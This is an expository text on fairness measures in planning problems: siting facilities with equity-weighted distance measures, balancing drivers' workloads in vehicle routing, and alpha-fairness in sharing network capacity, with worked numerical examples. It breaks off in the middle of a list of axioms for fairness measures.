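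## Siting services across a city: combining average distance with a fairness measure

Most cities have several facilities of each kind, and residents usually go to the nearest. Choosing sites only to make distances equal can put all the facilities far from everyone, so planners usually combine an inequality measure with average distance. Whether this prevents the problem depends on the inequality measure and its weight.

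### Equitable efficiency

Ogryczak's solution is to compare running sums, as in the previous section, starting from the longest journey. This comparison combines strong Pareto with the strict transfer principle. For example, distances of (2, 2, 2) have running sums of (2, 4, 6), while (3, 2, 1) has (3, 5, 6), so the first is better. Transferring 1 from the longest journey to the shortest turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 2). Ogryczak calls this relation equitable dominance, and a site is equitably efficient if no other available site dominates it.

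*Inequality Measures and Equitable Locations* (Ogryczak, 2005) adds a counterpart of Atkinson's result on Lorenz curves. If each extra kilometre is at least as hard as the one before, a dominated site never has a lower total burden than the site that dominates it. A planner can therefore rule out the dominated site without knowing how much harder a long journey is than a short one.

In a worked example, ten people live at kilometres 0, 4, 5, 6, 8, 17, 18, 19, 20 and 28 along a road, and a planner places two facilities, each at one of their homes.

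| Facilities at | Longest journey | Two longest | Three longest | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 19 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 23 | 0.56 |
| 4 and 20 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 0.48 |
| 0 and 20 | 8 | 16 | 22 | 37 | 0.44 |
| 0 and 28 | 11 | 21 | 30 | 61 | 0.34 |

The first pair minimises total distance, and the last minimises the Gini coefficient. The second and third both minimise the greatest distance, and the second is also the best pair under leximin. Pareto efficiency rules out none of them, because moving a facility always takes it farther from someone who lives beside it. Equitable efficiency rules out the last two. The pair at 0 and 28 has larger running sums than the others, and the pair at 0 and 20 is no better than 4 and 20 on any sum and worse on most. Choosing between the first two pairs means deciding whether shortening the longest journey by 1 kilometre justifies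 adding 2 kilometres to the total.

### How much weight inequality can have

Comparing every running sum is laborious, so many planners minimise a simpler score:

mean distance + λ × inequality measure.

This score can still favour remote sites. Suppose two people live 1 kilometre apart. A facility at one person's home gives distances of (0, 1), and a site 5 kilometres from both gives (5, 5). Half the mean difference, which equals the mean times the Gini coefficient, is 0.25 for the first site and 0 for the second. The scores are 0.5 + 0.25λ and 5, so the score favours the remote site if λ is above 18.

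Smaller weights can also lead a planner to reject a change that helps one person and harms nobody. If ten people each travel 10 kilometres, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0. If a new facility cuts one person's journey to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the mean falls to 9 but the standard deviation rises to 3. With λ = 1, the score rises from 10 to 12, so the planner would reject the new facility.

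Ogryczak proves that a score of this kind never ranks a site strictly above one that equitably dominates it if the inequality measure meets four conditions. The measure must be convex, double when all distances double, and stay the same when everyone's journey grows by the same amount. λ times the measure must also never exceed the gap between the greatest distance and the mean. This last condition prevents the score from rising when journeys become shorter. If nobody's distance increases, every change in distance is zero or negative, and the condition then ensures that the score of the list of changes is not positive. Convexity and the doubling condition then imply that the new score is no higher than the old one.

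The table gives the resulting limits on λ for n people.

| Inequality measure | Limit on λ | Limit for a million people |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance minus the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Half the mean difference | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation, counting only distances above the mean | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1/√n | 0.001 |
| Greatest deviation from the mean, in either direction | 1/(n − 1) | about 0.000001 |
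| Range | 1/n | 0.000001 |

At weights below these limits, the standard deviation and half the mean difference always lead to an equitably efficient site. The other measures can lead to a dominated site, but only if it ties with a better one on both the mean and the measure. The table omits the variance because variance quadruples when distances double, so no fixed weight is safe for every scale of distance.

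The strict limits at the bottom of the table apply to measures that respond strongly to one unusually short journey. In a large city, a planner who uses the range as the fairness measure and keeps to its limit is in effect minimising the mean distance. Measures that count only distances above the mean, or that compare all pairs of distances, allow a larger weight.

### Rank-weighted averages

A rank-weighted average of distances gives weight w₁ to the longest journey, w₂ to the next longest, and so on. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the longest journey gives maximin. If the weights are positive and fall strictly with each rank, every optimal site is equitably efficient. As the differences between successive weights grow without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

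Adding half the mean difference to the mean is an example, with weights

wᵢ = [n + (n − 2i + 1)λ] / n².

For three people and λ = 1, the weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1. The weighted average is 2 for (2, 2, 2) and 2.44 for (3, 2, 1). A large λ causes problems because the weight on the shortest journey, [n − (n − 1)λ]/n², becomes negative once λ exceeds n/(n − 1), so lengthening that journey improves the score.

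The limit that rules out remote sites also caps the priority the worst-off person can get. At λ = 1, the longest journey has a weight of (2n − 1)/n², slightly less than twice the average weight. On the road from the previous section, with six people at kilometre 0, three at 1 and one at 10, this rule puts the clinic at kilometre 0.5, so the remote person still travels 9.5 kilometres. To move the clinic to the centre at kilometre 5, the longest journey would need more than half the total weight, because each step from kilometre 1 towards the centre shortens one journey and lengthens nine. Steeper rank weights can do this without breaking either requirement, but half the mean difference cannot within its limit.

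A well-known compromise, the cent-dian, gives a weight of γ to the greatest distance and 1 − γ to the mean. This is the same as adding to the mean λ = γ times the gap between the greatest distance and the mean, so any γ below 1 stays within the limit in the table. A planner can raise γ to give the worst-off person as much priority as they want, but the cent-dian passes only the weak transfer principle, because transfers that don't involve the longest journey leave the score unchanged.

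General rank weights are hard to use at city scale because the computer must sort residents by distance while it is still choosing the sites. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) report in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* that a recent specialised method solved about a quarter of problems with 500 residential areas and 500 possible sites within two hours. Their own largest problem has 30,094 areas and 8,274 possible sites.

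### The Kolm–Pollak equivalent distance

Horton and colleagues instead use a measure based on the work of Serge-Christophe Kolm, which Maguire and Sheriff introduced in 2020 for environmental burdens. Like Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent income, the Kolm–Pollak equivalent is the distance that would be as bad as the actual distribution if everyone had to travel it. For distances z₁, …, zₙ it is

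K = (1/k) ln[(e^(kz₁) + … + e^(kzₙ)) / n], with k = a × (z₁ + … + zₙ) / (z₁² + … + zₙ²).

The parameter a represents aversion to inequality and usually lies between 0.5 and 2. Horton and colleagues write it as a negative number for burdens. The factor after it adjusts for the scale of the distances, so switching from metres to kilometres does not change the ranking. The next table gives K for four sets of distances, each with a mean of 100.

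| Distances | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50, 75, 125, 150 | 106.7 | 112.7 | 146.8 |
| 0, 0, 200, 200 | 124.0 | 143.4 | 197.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 400 | 142.9 | 190.9 | 389.0 |

As a approaches zero, K approaches the mean distance. As a grows without limit, K approaches the greatest distance, and for a given k, K is at most (ln n)/k below that distance. With k fixed, a Pigou–Dalton transfer always lowers K, because the exponential function steepens as distance increases, so the longer journey's term falls by more than the shorter one's rises. Shortening any journey also lowers K, so a site that minimises K is always equitably efficient. Adding 5 kilometres to every journey adds 5 kilometres to K, so a remote site does not score better merely because it is equally far from everyone.

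Horton and colleagues prefer this measure partly because it has what they call the mirror property, which the Gini coefficient lacks. With k fixed, the measure gives the same ranking whether the planner measures a burden or the corresponding benefit, such as 100 kilometres minus the distance. The paper wrongly lists the variance among measures that fail the transfer principle, since every Pigou–Dalton transfer lowers the variance.

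The guarantee about transfers does not hold if the analyst recalculates k for each distribution. Take distances of (0, 0, 100, 500) metres and a = 1, which give K = 205.7. A transfer of 50 metres from the third person to the second gives (0, 50, 50, 500). With the original k, K falls to 204.7. But the transfer also lowers the sum of squares, so a recalculated k is higher and K rises to 205.9. Although the difference is small, the recalculated measure fails even the weak transfer principle. A planner comparing sites should therefore use the same k for all of them.

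Fixing k also makes the measure practical for large problems. Each residential area is assigned to a single facility, so the analyst can compute e^(kd) in advance for every distance d between an area and a site, then minimise the population-weighted sum of these numbers. This problem has the same form as minimising total distance, and standard software can solve it. The New York version has more than 200 million yes-or-no variables. Since the final distances aren't known at the start, Horton and colleagues first estimate k from the existing facilities. In tests on 428 cities, this gave slightly less aversion to inequality than they intended, and a second run with an updated k corrected the difference almost exactly.

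### Supermarkets and polling places

Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States*, applied the method with a = 1 to the 500 largest American cities. They measured the walking distance from each census block to the nearest supermarket and considered the centres of small census areas as sites for new stores. The equivalent distance was 0.8 kilometres in New York, 1.9 in Houston and 4.8 in Austin. The average for all 500 cities was 2.29 kilometres.

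The study compared two ways of adding five stores in Miami, one minimising average distance and the other minimising K. Both led to nearly the same average and median distances, but minimising K did more for the blocks that had been furthest from a store. Minimising the average can favour crowded districts that already have stores, because small gains for many residents add up. In Miami, at least, improving access for the worst-served residents had very little effect on how far others had to travel.

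Horton and colleagues also calculated how many stores each city would need to reach a target. Miami starts at 1,040 metres, the 12th best of the 500 cities. It would need 12 more stores to reach 800 metres, which they count as a ten-minute walk, and over 100 more to reach 400 metres. A quarter of the cities could reach 1,200 metres, or 15 minutes, with five or fewer new stores. Only a tenth could reach 400 metres with the sites considered, and those cities would need more than 100 stores on average.

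These targets do not guarantee a short walk for everybody. If half of a city's residents live 500 metres from a store and half live 1,600 metres away, the equivalent distance with a = 1 is 1,160 metres. The city meets the 15-minute target although half its residents have a 20-minute walk. The ranking of cities also needs some caution because k depends on each city's own distances. The study covers only the distance to the nearest store, not prices or whether the store can serve everyone nearby.

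Advocacy groups used the same model to propose early-voting sites in a Georgia county before the 2024 presidential election. In a related example from Horton and colleagues, the possible sites in Gwinnett County, Georgia, include churches and fire stations that the planner would rather not disrupt. With 20 sites and no restrictions, the lowest equivalent distance is 3,197 metres, but that plan uses eight churches or fire stations. Excluding these buildings raises the distance to 3,524 metres. A third plan adds a penalty of about 41 metres for each one, so the model selects such a building only if it reduces the equivalent distance by at least that much. This plan uses two of them, and its equivalent distance is 3,263 metres. Because the penalty is in metres, people outside the planning office can easily judge whether it is reasonable.

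### Squared distances and balanced facilities

*Equity-efficiency bicriteria location* puts a single facility in a plane and works with squared distances. It justifies them with the example of fire stations, because the area a fire has burned grows roughly with the square of the time before firefighters arrive. If F is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of squared distances, weighted by population shares, and G is the mean squared distance, the model minimises

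θF + (1 − θ)G

for every θ from 0 to 1. At θ = 0, the best site is the centre of gravity of the population. F is twice the measure that Ogryczak limits to a weight of 1, so his guarantee covers only values of θ up to one third, and only for transfers of squared distance.

Higher values of θ can bring back remote sites. Suppose three people live almost in a line, at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), with distances in kilometres. The only point equally far from all three is about 5 kilometres from each, and it has the lowest possible F. A planner who allows such distant sites and uses a θ above about 0.99 would choose it, even though a site between the homes is within about 1 kilometre of everyone.

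Blanco and Gázquez (2022), in *Fairness in maximal covering location problems*, study a different kind of fairness, in which the planner tries to balance the numbers served by different facilities (their loads). Each facility serves only people within a fixed radius. The objective combines rank weights with alpha-fairness, the family based on Atkinson's welfare functions. In one example with three facilities, the plan with the greatest coverage serves 65.7% of demand, with loads of 1,723, 2,365 and 2,804. A more balanced plan has loads of 2,126, 2,162 and 2,278 but covers only 62.58%. The price of fairness, the proportion of the maximum coverage that the planner gives up, is about 4.7%.

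Without rank weights, alpha-fairness still selects the first plan at α = 1 and α = 2, and the second only at α = 3. Balancing loads can make sense for schools or network routers, where crowding harms users. But the second plan serves 326 fewer units of demand, and the measure does not account for who loses service. Moving users from a busy facility to a quiet one is a Pigou–Dalton transfer between facilities, but it may not help the worse-off residents.

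### Convex fairness measures

Many of the measures above are convex fairness measures, a family that Tsang and Shehadeh (2022) define in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness*. Each measure in the family is continuous, anonymous and convex, and is zero only under perfect equality. It doubles when all outcomes double and stays the same when everyone's outcome changes by the same amount. Every such measure passes the weak transfer principle. The family includes the range, the standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the sum of all pairwise gaps.

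Their main theorem describes each of these measures using a list of one or more sets of rank weights. The weights in each set add up to zero and never decrease from the shortest journey to the longest. The measure is the largest weighted sum of journey lengths that any set on its list produces. The range needs only one set, with a weight of −1 for the shortest journey, 1 for the longest and 0 for the rest. Other measures need several sets. For three people, the weights (−1, ½, ½) compare the nearest person's journey with the average of the other two, and (−½, −½, 1) compare the furthest person's journey with the average of the other two.

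| Distances | (−1, ½, ½) | (−½, −½, 1) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The higher score is always 1.5 times the greatest deviation from the mean. A planner who is unsure which comparison matters more can use both sets of weights and judge each site by its worse result. One algorithm can then handle the whole family.

The theorem also makes Ogryczak's limits easier to understand. In the mean, the shortest journey has a weight of 1/n. If a fairness measure gives that journey a weight of −v, the planner can safely add λ times the measure to the mean provided λv is at most 1/n. For the range, v is 1, so the limit on λ is 1/n, as before. Tsang and Shehadeh allow any positive λ and leave the balance between fairness and efficiency to the planner, who must therefore check this condition. Their alternative, minimising total distance subject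 to a cap on inequality, needs similar care because a cap of zero would make the planner reject distances of (0, 1) and accept (5, 5), where both journeys are longer.

### What the weight means

A planner who uses the cent-dian with weight γ would accept an increase of up to γ/(1 − γ) kilometres in the average distance to reduce the greatest distance by 1 kilometre. Horton and colleagues complain that γ is hard to interpret, beyond the fact that a larger value gives more importance to the greatest distance, and its practical meaning does depend on population. At γ = 0.5, the planner would accept up to 10,000 extra person-kilometres for the same 1-kilometre reduction in a town of 10,000 people, and up to a million in a city of a million.

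A small change in the weight γ can also move the best site a long way. On the ten-person road, the best site is kilometre 0 for γ below 1/6, kilometre 1 for γ between 1/6 and 4/9, and kilometre 5 above that. Raising γ from 0.44 to 0.45 therefore moves the clinic 4 kilometres, while doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 leaves the clinic in the same place.

Ogryczak suggests expressing each objective's loss as a percentage of the gap between its best value and its value when the planner optimises only the other objective. On this road, the average distance ranges from 1.3 to 4.7 kilometres and the greatest distance from 5 to 10. A planner who treats the two percentages equally and minimises the larger one puts the clinic at about kilometre 2.7, where both losses are 46%. These percentages are easier to explain than γ, but they depend on which sites are available. If the planner rules out everything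 beyond kilometre 3, the same method moves the clinic to kilometre 1.7, even though kilometre 2.7 is still allowed.

Another reply is to avoid choosing a weight in advance. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, objects that methods based on a utility function require the planner to guess the function before the analysis and then offer only one compromise. The squared-distance model instead plots all the best combinations of its two objectives, so the planner can see the trade-off at each site. This seems a better basis for a public decision, provided the planner first removes any equitably dominated sites.

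Plotting the alternatives also reveals sites that no weighted sum would select. In one of Ogryczak's examples, three sites give two people distances of (10, 17), (12.8, 16) and (15, 15). All three are equitably efficient, but no positive weight on the mean difference makes the middle one best. Minimising the larger of two weighted terms, one for the mean and one for the greatest distance, can select it. With weights of 0.526 on the mean and 0.474 on the greatest distance, the three sites score 8.05, 7.58 and 7.89.

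The Kolm–Pollak measure trades one person's distance against another's at a clearer rate. At the optimum, it gives a metre of one person's distance e^(kd) times as much weight as a metre for someone who lives d metres closer to a facility. In one of Horton and colleagues' examples, Santa Rosa in California, k is 0.000693 per metre, so a metre counts twice as much for someone who lives a kilometre further away. This rate does not depend on the city's population.

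The next table applies the same rate to the ten-person road and compares it with the other rules.

| Rule | Site | Total distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus half the mean difference, λ = 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 9.5 |
| Cent-dian, γ = 0.3 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Equal percentage losses | 2.7 | 28.6 | 7.3 |
| Kolm–Pollak, doubling every kilometre | 3.5 | 35.4 | 6.5 |
| Cent-dian, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 47 | 5 |

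The best site under the Kolm–Pollak measure moves gradually as k rises instead of jumping between a few points. The measure's parameter a is harder to interpret than k, because the same value gives different exchange rates in different cities. In a city where every distance is half as long as in Santa Rosa, the same a doubles k, and a metre counts four times as much for someone a kilometre further away. Planners who want the public to understand the choice should therefore state k, or the distance over which a metre's importance doubles.

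## Sharing delivery work among drivers

A company that delivers from one depot has to decide which driver serves which customers, and in what order. Operations researchers call this the vehicle routing problem. Each driver's route starts and ends at the depot, every customer gets one visit, and no vehicle carries more than its capacity. The plan with the least total distance can give one driver a much longer day than another. Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016), in *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*, solved 60 small cases exactly and found that the longest route in the minimum-distance plan was on average about twice as long as the shortest.

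Planners can remove some of this imbalance without adding much distance. In the same cases, the reasonable compromise with the next-lowest total distance was only about 2% longer, and it reduced the gap between the longest and shortest routes by around 40%. A planner needs a measure of balance to look for such compromises. Workloads are burdens, like journeys to a clinic, so a Pigou–Dalton transfer moves work from a driver with more to a driver with less, and maximin minimises the largest workload.

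### Six measures of balance

Matl and colleagues compared six common measures. The table shows which ones they found to satisfy monotonicity and the transfer principle. Monotonicity is weak if lengthening a route never improves the score, and strong if it always makes the score worse.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Transfer principle |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum (longest route) | weak | weak |
| Leximin (longest, then second longest, and so on) | strong | strict |
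| Range | fails | weak |
| Mean deviation | fails | weak |
| Standard deviation | fails | strict |
| Gini coefficient | fails | strict |

The maximum and leximin both rank workloads of (19, 19, 11, 1) above (20, 10, 10, 10), because the longest route is shorter.

The last four measures have a different weakness. They all rate workloads of (10, 9, 8, 7) as more equal than (5, 4, 2, 1), even though every driver works less in the second plan.

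### How detours can make a plan look fairer

The transfer principle compares only plans with the same total, and moving a customer from one driver to another usually changes the total distance. In one of the 60 cases, Matl and colleagues list 28 efficient plans for five drivers. A plan is efficient under a measure if no other plan is at least as good on both total distance and that measure, and better on one of them. No two of the 28 plans have the same total distance, so the transfer principle alone cannot rank any of them.

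The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle has slightly more influence when combined with strong Pareto, but it can never justify extra driving, because transfers leave the total unchanged. Monotonicity matters much more here, as five of the plans show.

| Plan | Route lengths | Total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.15, 78.04, 68.96, 53.13, 43.17 | 340.45 | 53.98 |
| B | 78.04, 74.67, 68.96, 68.61, 67.16 | 357.45 | 10.88 |
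| C | 78.04, 74.67, 72.19, 68.96, 68.61 | 362.47 | 9.44 |
| D | 75.48, 74.67, 74.60, 72.80, 72.21 | 369.76 | 3.27 |
| E | 81.90, 81.75, 81.45, 81.32, 81.28 | 407.69 | 0.62 |

Plan A has the shortest total distance, and D is the best under leximin. The range of route lengths falls from 3.27 in D to 0.62 in E, and the mean deviation, standard deviation and Gini coefficient fall too. But every driver travels further in E, because even its shortest route is longer than the longest route in D. The total distance is 10% greater in E than in D, partly because E's routes visit customers in a needlessly long order.

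Matl and colleagues call a plan inconsistent if it has a better inequality score than some cheaper plan in which no driver's route is longer. Plan E is inconsistent because it scores better than plan D, which is cheaper and gives no driver a longer route. This is the same problem as with the facility equally far from everyone, except that the planner lengthens routes instead of moving a building.

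They prove two results for any measure that satisfies monotonicity, even in its weak form:

- **Every efficient plan uses only shortest routes.** Suppose an efficient plan contains a route with a needless detour. Putting that driver's customers in the shortest order lowers the total and lengthens nobody's route, so by monotonicity the inequality score does not get worse. The new plan is cheaper and scores at least as well, so the original plan was not efficient.
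- **No efficient plan is inconsistent.** An inconsistent plan would need a better score than a cheaper plan whose routes are all the same length or shorter. Moving from the cheaper plan to the inconsistent one only lengthens routes, and by monotonicity this cannot improve the score.

The second proof does not use efficiency, so under a monotone measure no plan at all can be inconsistent.

### How often it happens

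The 60 cases each had 14 customers and between two and five vehicles. Matl and colleagues listed every feasible plan, so they could find all the efficient ones for each measure. The next table gives the average number of efficient plans per case, the percentage that used only shortest routes, and the percentage that were consistent.

| Measure | Efficient plans | Only shortest routes | Consistent |
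|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Leximin | 4.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Range | 30.2 | 18% | 14% |
| Mean deviation | 43.2 | 15% | 11% |
| Standard deviation | 39.4 | 16% | 11% |
| Gini coefficient | 39.0 | 15% | 12% |

The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient pass the strict transfer principle, but they did no better at avoiding inconsistent plans than the range, which passes only the weak form. These percentages count every efficient plan equally, whatever its cost. The inconsistent plans were mostly among the more expensive ones, so the percentages overstate how often a cost-conscious planner would end up with an inconsistent plan.

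When Matl and colleagues solved the cases again, requiring every route to be the shortest one for its customers, about 70% of the efficient plans under the four non-monotone measures were still inconsistent. Under this rule, a planner can still lengthen routes by giving drivers customers who live far apart. Plan C, for example, uses only shortest routes, but three of its drivers travel further than their counterparts in B and nobody travels less. With the rule in place, the plan with the smallest range in this case had a total of 497.99, about 35% more than D.

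A minimum length for every route can also lead to inconsistent plans under any measure, because it forces planners to lengthen short routes. Where customers specify delivery times, a planner can lengthen a short route by adding waiting time instead of driving.

Matl and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold when a planner minimises a weighted sum of total distance and inequality, but this is true only if the weight on inequality is large. Ogryczak's limits for facility sites also apply to routes. With five drivers, minimising the mean length plus λ times the range never selects an inconsistent plan if λ is below 1/5. With λ = 0.19, the planner chooses plan B, which adds 5% to the shortest total distance and cuts the range from 53.98 to 10.88. Plan E scores better than D only when λ is above about 2.9. A planner can therefore keep the range safely only by giving it a modest weight.

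For workloads measured by distance, Matl and colleagues recommend the maximum or leximin. They consider the maximum more practical because leximin is harder to implement and its results harder to present. Leximin seems the better choice where the planner can compute it, since it satisfies both tests in their strict forms and yielded about 20% more compromises in these cases.

### Parcels, stops and other fixed totals

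Companies can measure a driver's workload by more than distance. A parcel company may count stops, while a grocery distributor may care more about the load each driver carries. The total number of stops and the total load are fixed, because every plan delivers the same goods to the same customers. A follow-up paper, *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2018), summarises how the importance of each condition depends on whether the total is fixed or varies between plans.

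| Total workload | Monotonicity | Transfer principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (stops, load) | irrelevant | useful |
| Variable (distance, driving time) | critical | marginal |

When the total workload is fixed, one driver can get more work only if another gets less, so the monotonicity requirement never applies. Efficient plans also contain no detours, because a detour adds distance without changing how many parcels any driver carries.

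The transfer principle can now distinguish between plans. In one of the follow-up's cases, two plans have the same cost and the same total load of 1,116 units, with driver loads of (275, 273, 262, 213, 93) in the first and (275, 262, 247, 239, 93) in the second. Two Pigou–Dalton transfers turn the first list into the second. The driver with 273 units gives 11 to the driver with 213, and the driver with 262 gives that same driver 15. Both plans have the same maximum and range, so a planner who uses either measure may get the less equal plan. The more equal plan is better under leximin, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient, as the strict principle requires.

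However, the transfer principle cannot rank every pair of plans with the same total load. Two other plans in the same case also have equal costs, with loads of (247, 230, 219, 210, 210) and (257, 217, 216, 213, 213). Their Lorenz curves cross, so no series of Pigou–Dalton transfers can turn either plan into the other. The second plan has a slightly lower Gini coefficient, but the first does better on the other five measures.

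Matl and colleagues combined the six measures with three kinds of workload (distance, load and stops) and tested all 18 combinations on 40 cases with 20 customers and another 70 with up to about 200. They took the efficient plans for one combination and calculated what share of the best achievable trade-off between cost and balance those plans offered under another. In the larger cases, plans chosen using the standard deviation of loads achieved 99.5% of the best result when judged by the Gini coefficient of loads, but only 34% when judged by the standard deviation of distances.

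The researchers conclude that the choice of workload matters more than the choice of measure. This is persuasive for loads, but their figures show an important exception for distance. Even after they removed inconsistent plans, the plans that minimised the longest route achieved only 43% of the best result under the standard deviation of distances, so a planner who balances distance still has to choose the measure carefully.

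### Keeping the range and requiring shortest routes

Recent work accepts that non-monotone measures reward detours, but some of it still uses them. In *Fair Vehicle Routing via Bilevel Optimization*, Ljubić, Puerto and Torrejon (2026) keep the range, the Gini coefficient and the variance, but require each driver to take the shortest route through the customers the planner assigns. They argue that minimising the longest route captures less about overall inequality than these measures do. The next table gives the results for an example with six customers and two drivers.

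| Objective | Route lengths | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Longest route | 45.03, 49.06 | 94.09 |
| Range, detours allowed | 56.57, 56.61 | 113.18 |
| Range, shortest routes only | 50.48, 53.52 | 104.00 |

Requiring shortest routes removes about half of the extra distance, but both drivers still travel further than when the planner minimises the longest route. Together they cover almost 10 more units of distance to narrow the gap between their route lengths by 1. Ljubić and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of inconsistency can remain.

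Matl and colleagues prove that with two drivers, any plan that is costlier and better balanced than the leximin plan is inconsistent. Leximin minimizes the longest route first, so the costlier plan's longer route cannot be shorter than the leximin plan's. If its other route were shorter, the gap between the two would be wider and the balance worse. The other route must therefore be at least as long, so neither driver gains. Leximin takes every route into account without rewarding extra driving, so it avoids the fair objection that the maximum overlooks most of the distribution.

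van Rossum, Chen and Lodi (2026), in *Enforcing TSP-Optimality in Fair Vehicle Routing by Cutting Planes*, also minimise the range over shortest routes. In one of their examples with two vehicles, a detour would cut the range from 227 to 87. Their algorithm looks for sequences of stops that have a shorter alternative order with the same start and end, and adds constraints that forbid them. It found a provably optimal plan within an hour in 176 of 180 cases with five vehicles and up to 25 customers.

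They also limit total distance to 1%, 5% or 10% above the minimum, which provides a second safeguard. In the five-driver case above, shortest routes and a 10% limit lead to plan D, which leximin also selects. But the safeguard depends on the limit chosen. At 7%, minimising the range leads to the inconsistent plan C.

Measures of this kind are also still used in practice. *Development of a Bio-Inspired Routing Algorithm According to Values of Solidarity* (2026) describes software for the bike couriers of Señoritas Courier, with a penalty proportional to the disparity in the distances they ride. Lengthening the shortest route can reduce this penalty. The developers set the penalty's weight by comparing the software's routes with ones the group had planned by hand. This should help expose needless detours, but it does not guarantee that there are none.

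### Balancing the work over a week

All these plans balance drivers' work within a single day, but drivers may not mind a long Monday if Tuesday is short. Nekooghadirli, Gendreau and colleagues (2026), in *Workload equity in multiperiod vehicle routing problems*, use this flexibility to avoid most of the conflict between cost and balance. They first find the cheapest routes for each day, then assign those routes to drivers so that the largest total distance any driver travels over the period is as small as possible. For example, if the cheapest routes on each of two days are 60 and 40 kilometres long, two drivers can swap routes on the second day so that each travels 100 kilometres in total.

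If the planner fixes the routes before assigning them to drivers, the total distance is constant. The planner then cannot improve balance by adding a detour, and any distance taken from one driver goes to the others. The largest workload is therefore at least an equal share, which is the total distance divided by the number of drivers. The table shows how far the largest workload exceeded an equal share, on average, in 100 cases with 50 customers a day.

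| Days | Largest workload above an equal share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% |

The maximum workload is a fairly complete measure of balance when it is this close to an equal share. In a team of ten, if nobody is more than 0.3% above the average, nobody can be more than 2.7% below it. Minimising the maximum adds no distance, but it requires the same drivers to be available throughout the period and customers' orders to be known in advance. It also does not shorten an exhausting day, so a planner may still need a daily limit on route length.

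## Sharing network capacity: alpha-fairness and bargaining rules

Unlike delivery planners, who divide a burden, the operator of a communications network divides something every user wants more of. The network consists of links with limited capacity. Each user sends a stream of data, called a flow, along a fixed route, and the flow takes up capacity on every link it crosses. The operator sets each flow's rate, which here is also its utility. Like the costly patient, a user whose flow crosses more links needs more of the shared capacity to reach the same utility.

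### Two links and three flows

Suppose two links in a row each have a capacity of 1. A long flow crosses both, and each link also carries one short flow. If the long flow has rate x, each short flow can have a rate of at most 1 − x, so the total is at most 2 − x. Any increase in x therefore reduces the maximum rate of each short flow by the same amount.

Under alpha-fairness, the operator maximises the sum of scores behind the Atkinson index, with α in place of ε:

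W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or Σ ln uᵢ when α = 1.

At the optimal rates, a tiny increase in the long flow's rate adds as much utility as the two short flows together lose, so x^(−α) = 2(1 − x)^(−α), which gives x = 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)). The last column of the table compares the long flow's rate with the 0.5 it would have under maximin.

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total | Loss of total | Long flow's shortfall |
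|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.667 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 1.586 | 21% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 1.517 | 24% | 3% |
| limit (maximin) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 0% |

At α = 1 the operator maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates, which is equivalent to maximising their product. The long flow then takes 1/3 of each of the two links, and each short flow takes 2/3 of its single link. Every flow therefore uses the same total capacity, just as every patient received the same amount of money at ε = 1.

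This allocation is called "proportionally fair" because, as Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis explain in *The Price of Fairness*, no other feasible allocation offers percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. Maximin fails this standard here. It gives all three flows 0.5, so cutting the long flow by 10% allows both short flows to gain 10%. At the proportionally fair rates, the same 10% cut raises each short flow by only 5%. These gains add up to no more than the loss, so the operator has no reason to make the cut.

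Longer routes make the choice of α more important. If the long flow crosses ten links, each with its own short flow, it gets 0.09 at α = 1, 0.24 at α = 2 and 0.5 under maximin. The total under maximin is 5.5, out of a possible 10.

### The exchange rate between richer and poorer users

Chen and Hooker interpret α as setting an exchange rate, as ε does in Atkinson's index. A tiny gain to a user at uᵢ balances a loss (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large to a user at uⱼ. A Pigou–Dalton transfer is a series of tiny one-for-one exchanges in which the giver stays ahead of the receiver until the end. If α is positive, the gain at each step outweighs the equal loss, so W rises and the strict transfer principle holds. At α = 0 the exchange rate is always 1, so only the weak form holds. When α is 1 or more, the strict result also requires every flow to have a positive rate. If one flow has a rate of 0, W is minus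 infinity whatever the others have, so moving from (0, 2, 6) to (0, 4, 4) doesn't improve it.

The test barely helps the operator of the two-link network choose x. Each choice of x that fills the links produces a different total, so no transfer leads from one of these allocations to another. Adding strong Pareto rules out only rates above 0.5 for the long flow. At 0.6, for example, the lowest rate, the sum of the two lowest rates and the total are all smaller than at 0.5. Every rate from 0 to 0.5 remains, so the operator needs some other argument for choosing among them.

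### Axioms for a fairness measure

Lan and colleagues (2010), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness in Network Resource Allocation*, look for such arguments in the properties that a measure of fairness should have. They propose five axioms for a measure f, where higher means fairer:

- Continuity: a small change in the rates changes f only slightly.
- Homogeneity: multiplying all rates by the same number leaves f unchanged.
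- Saturation: when many users have equal rates, adding one more equal user hardly changes f.
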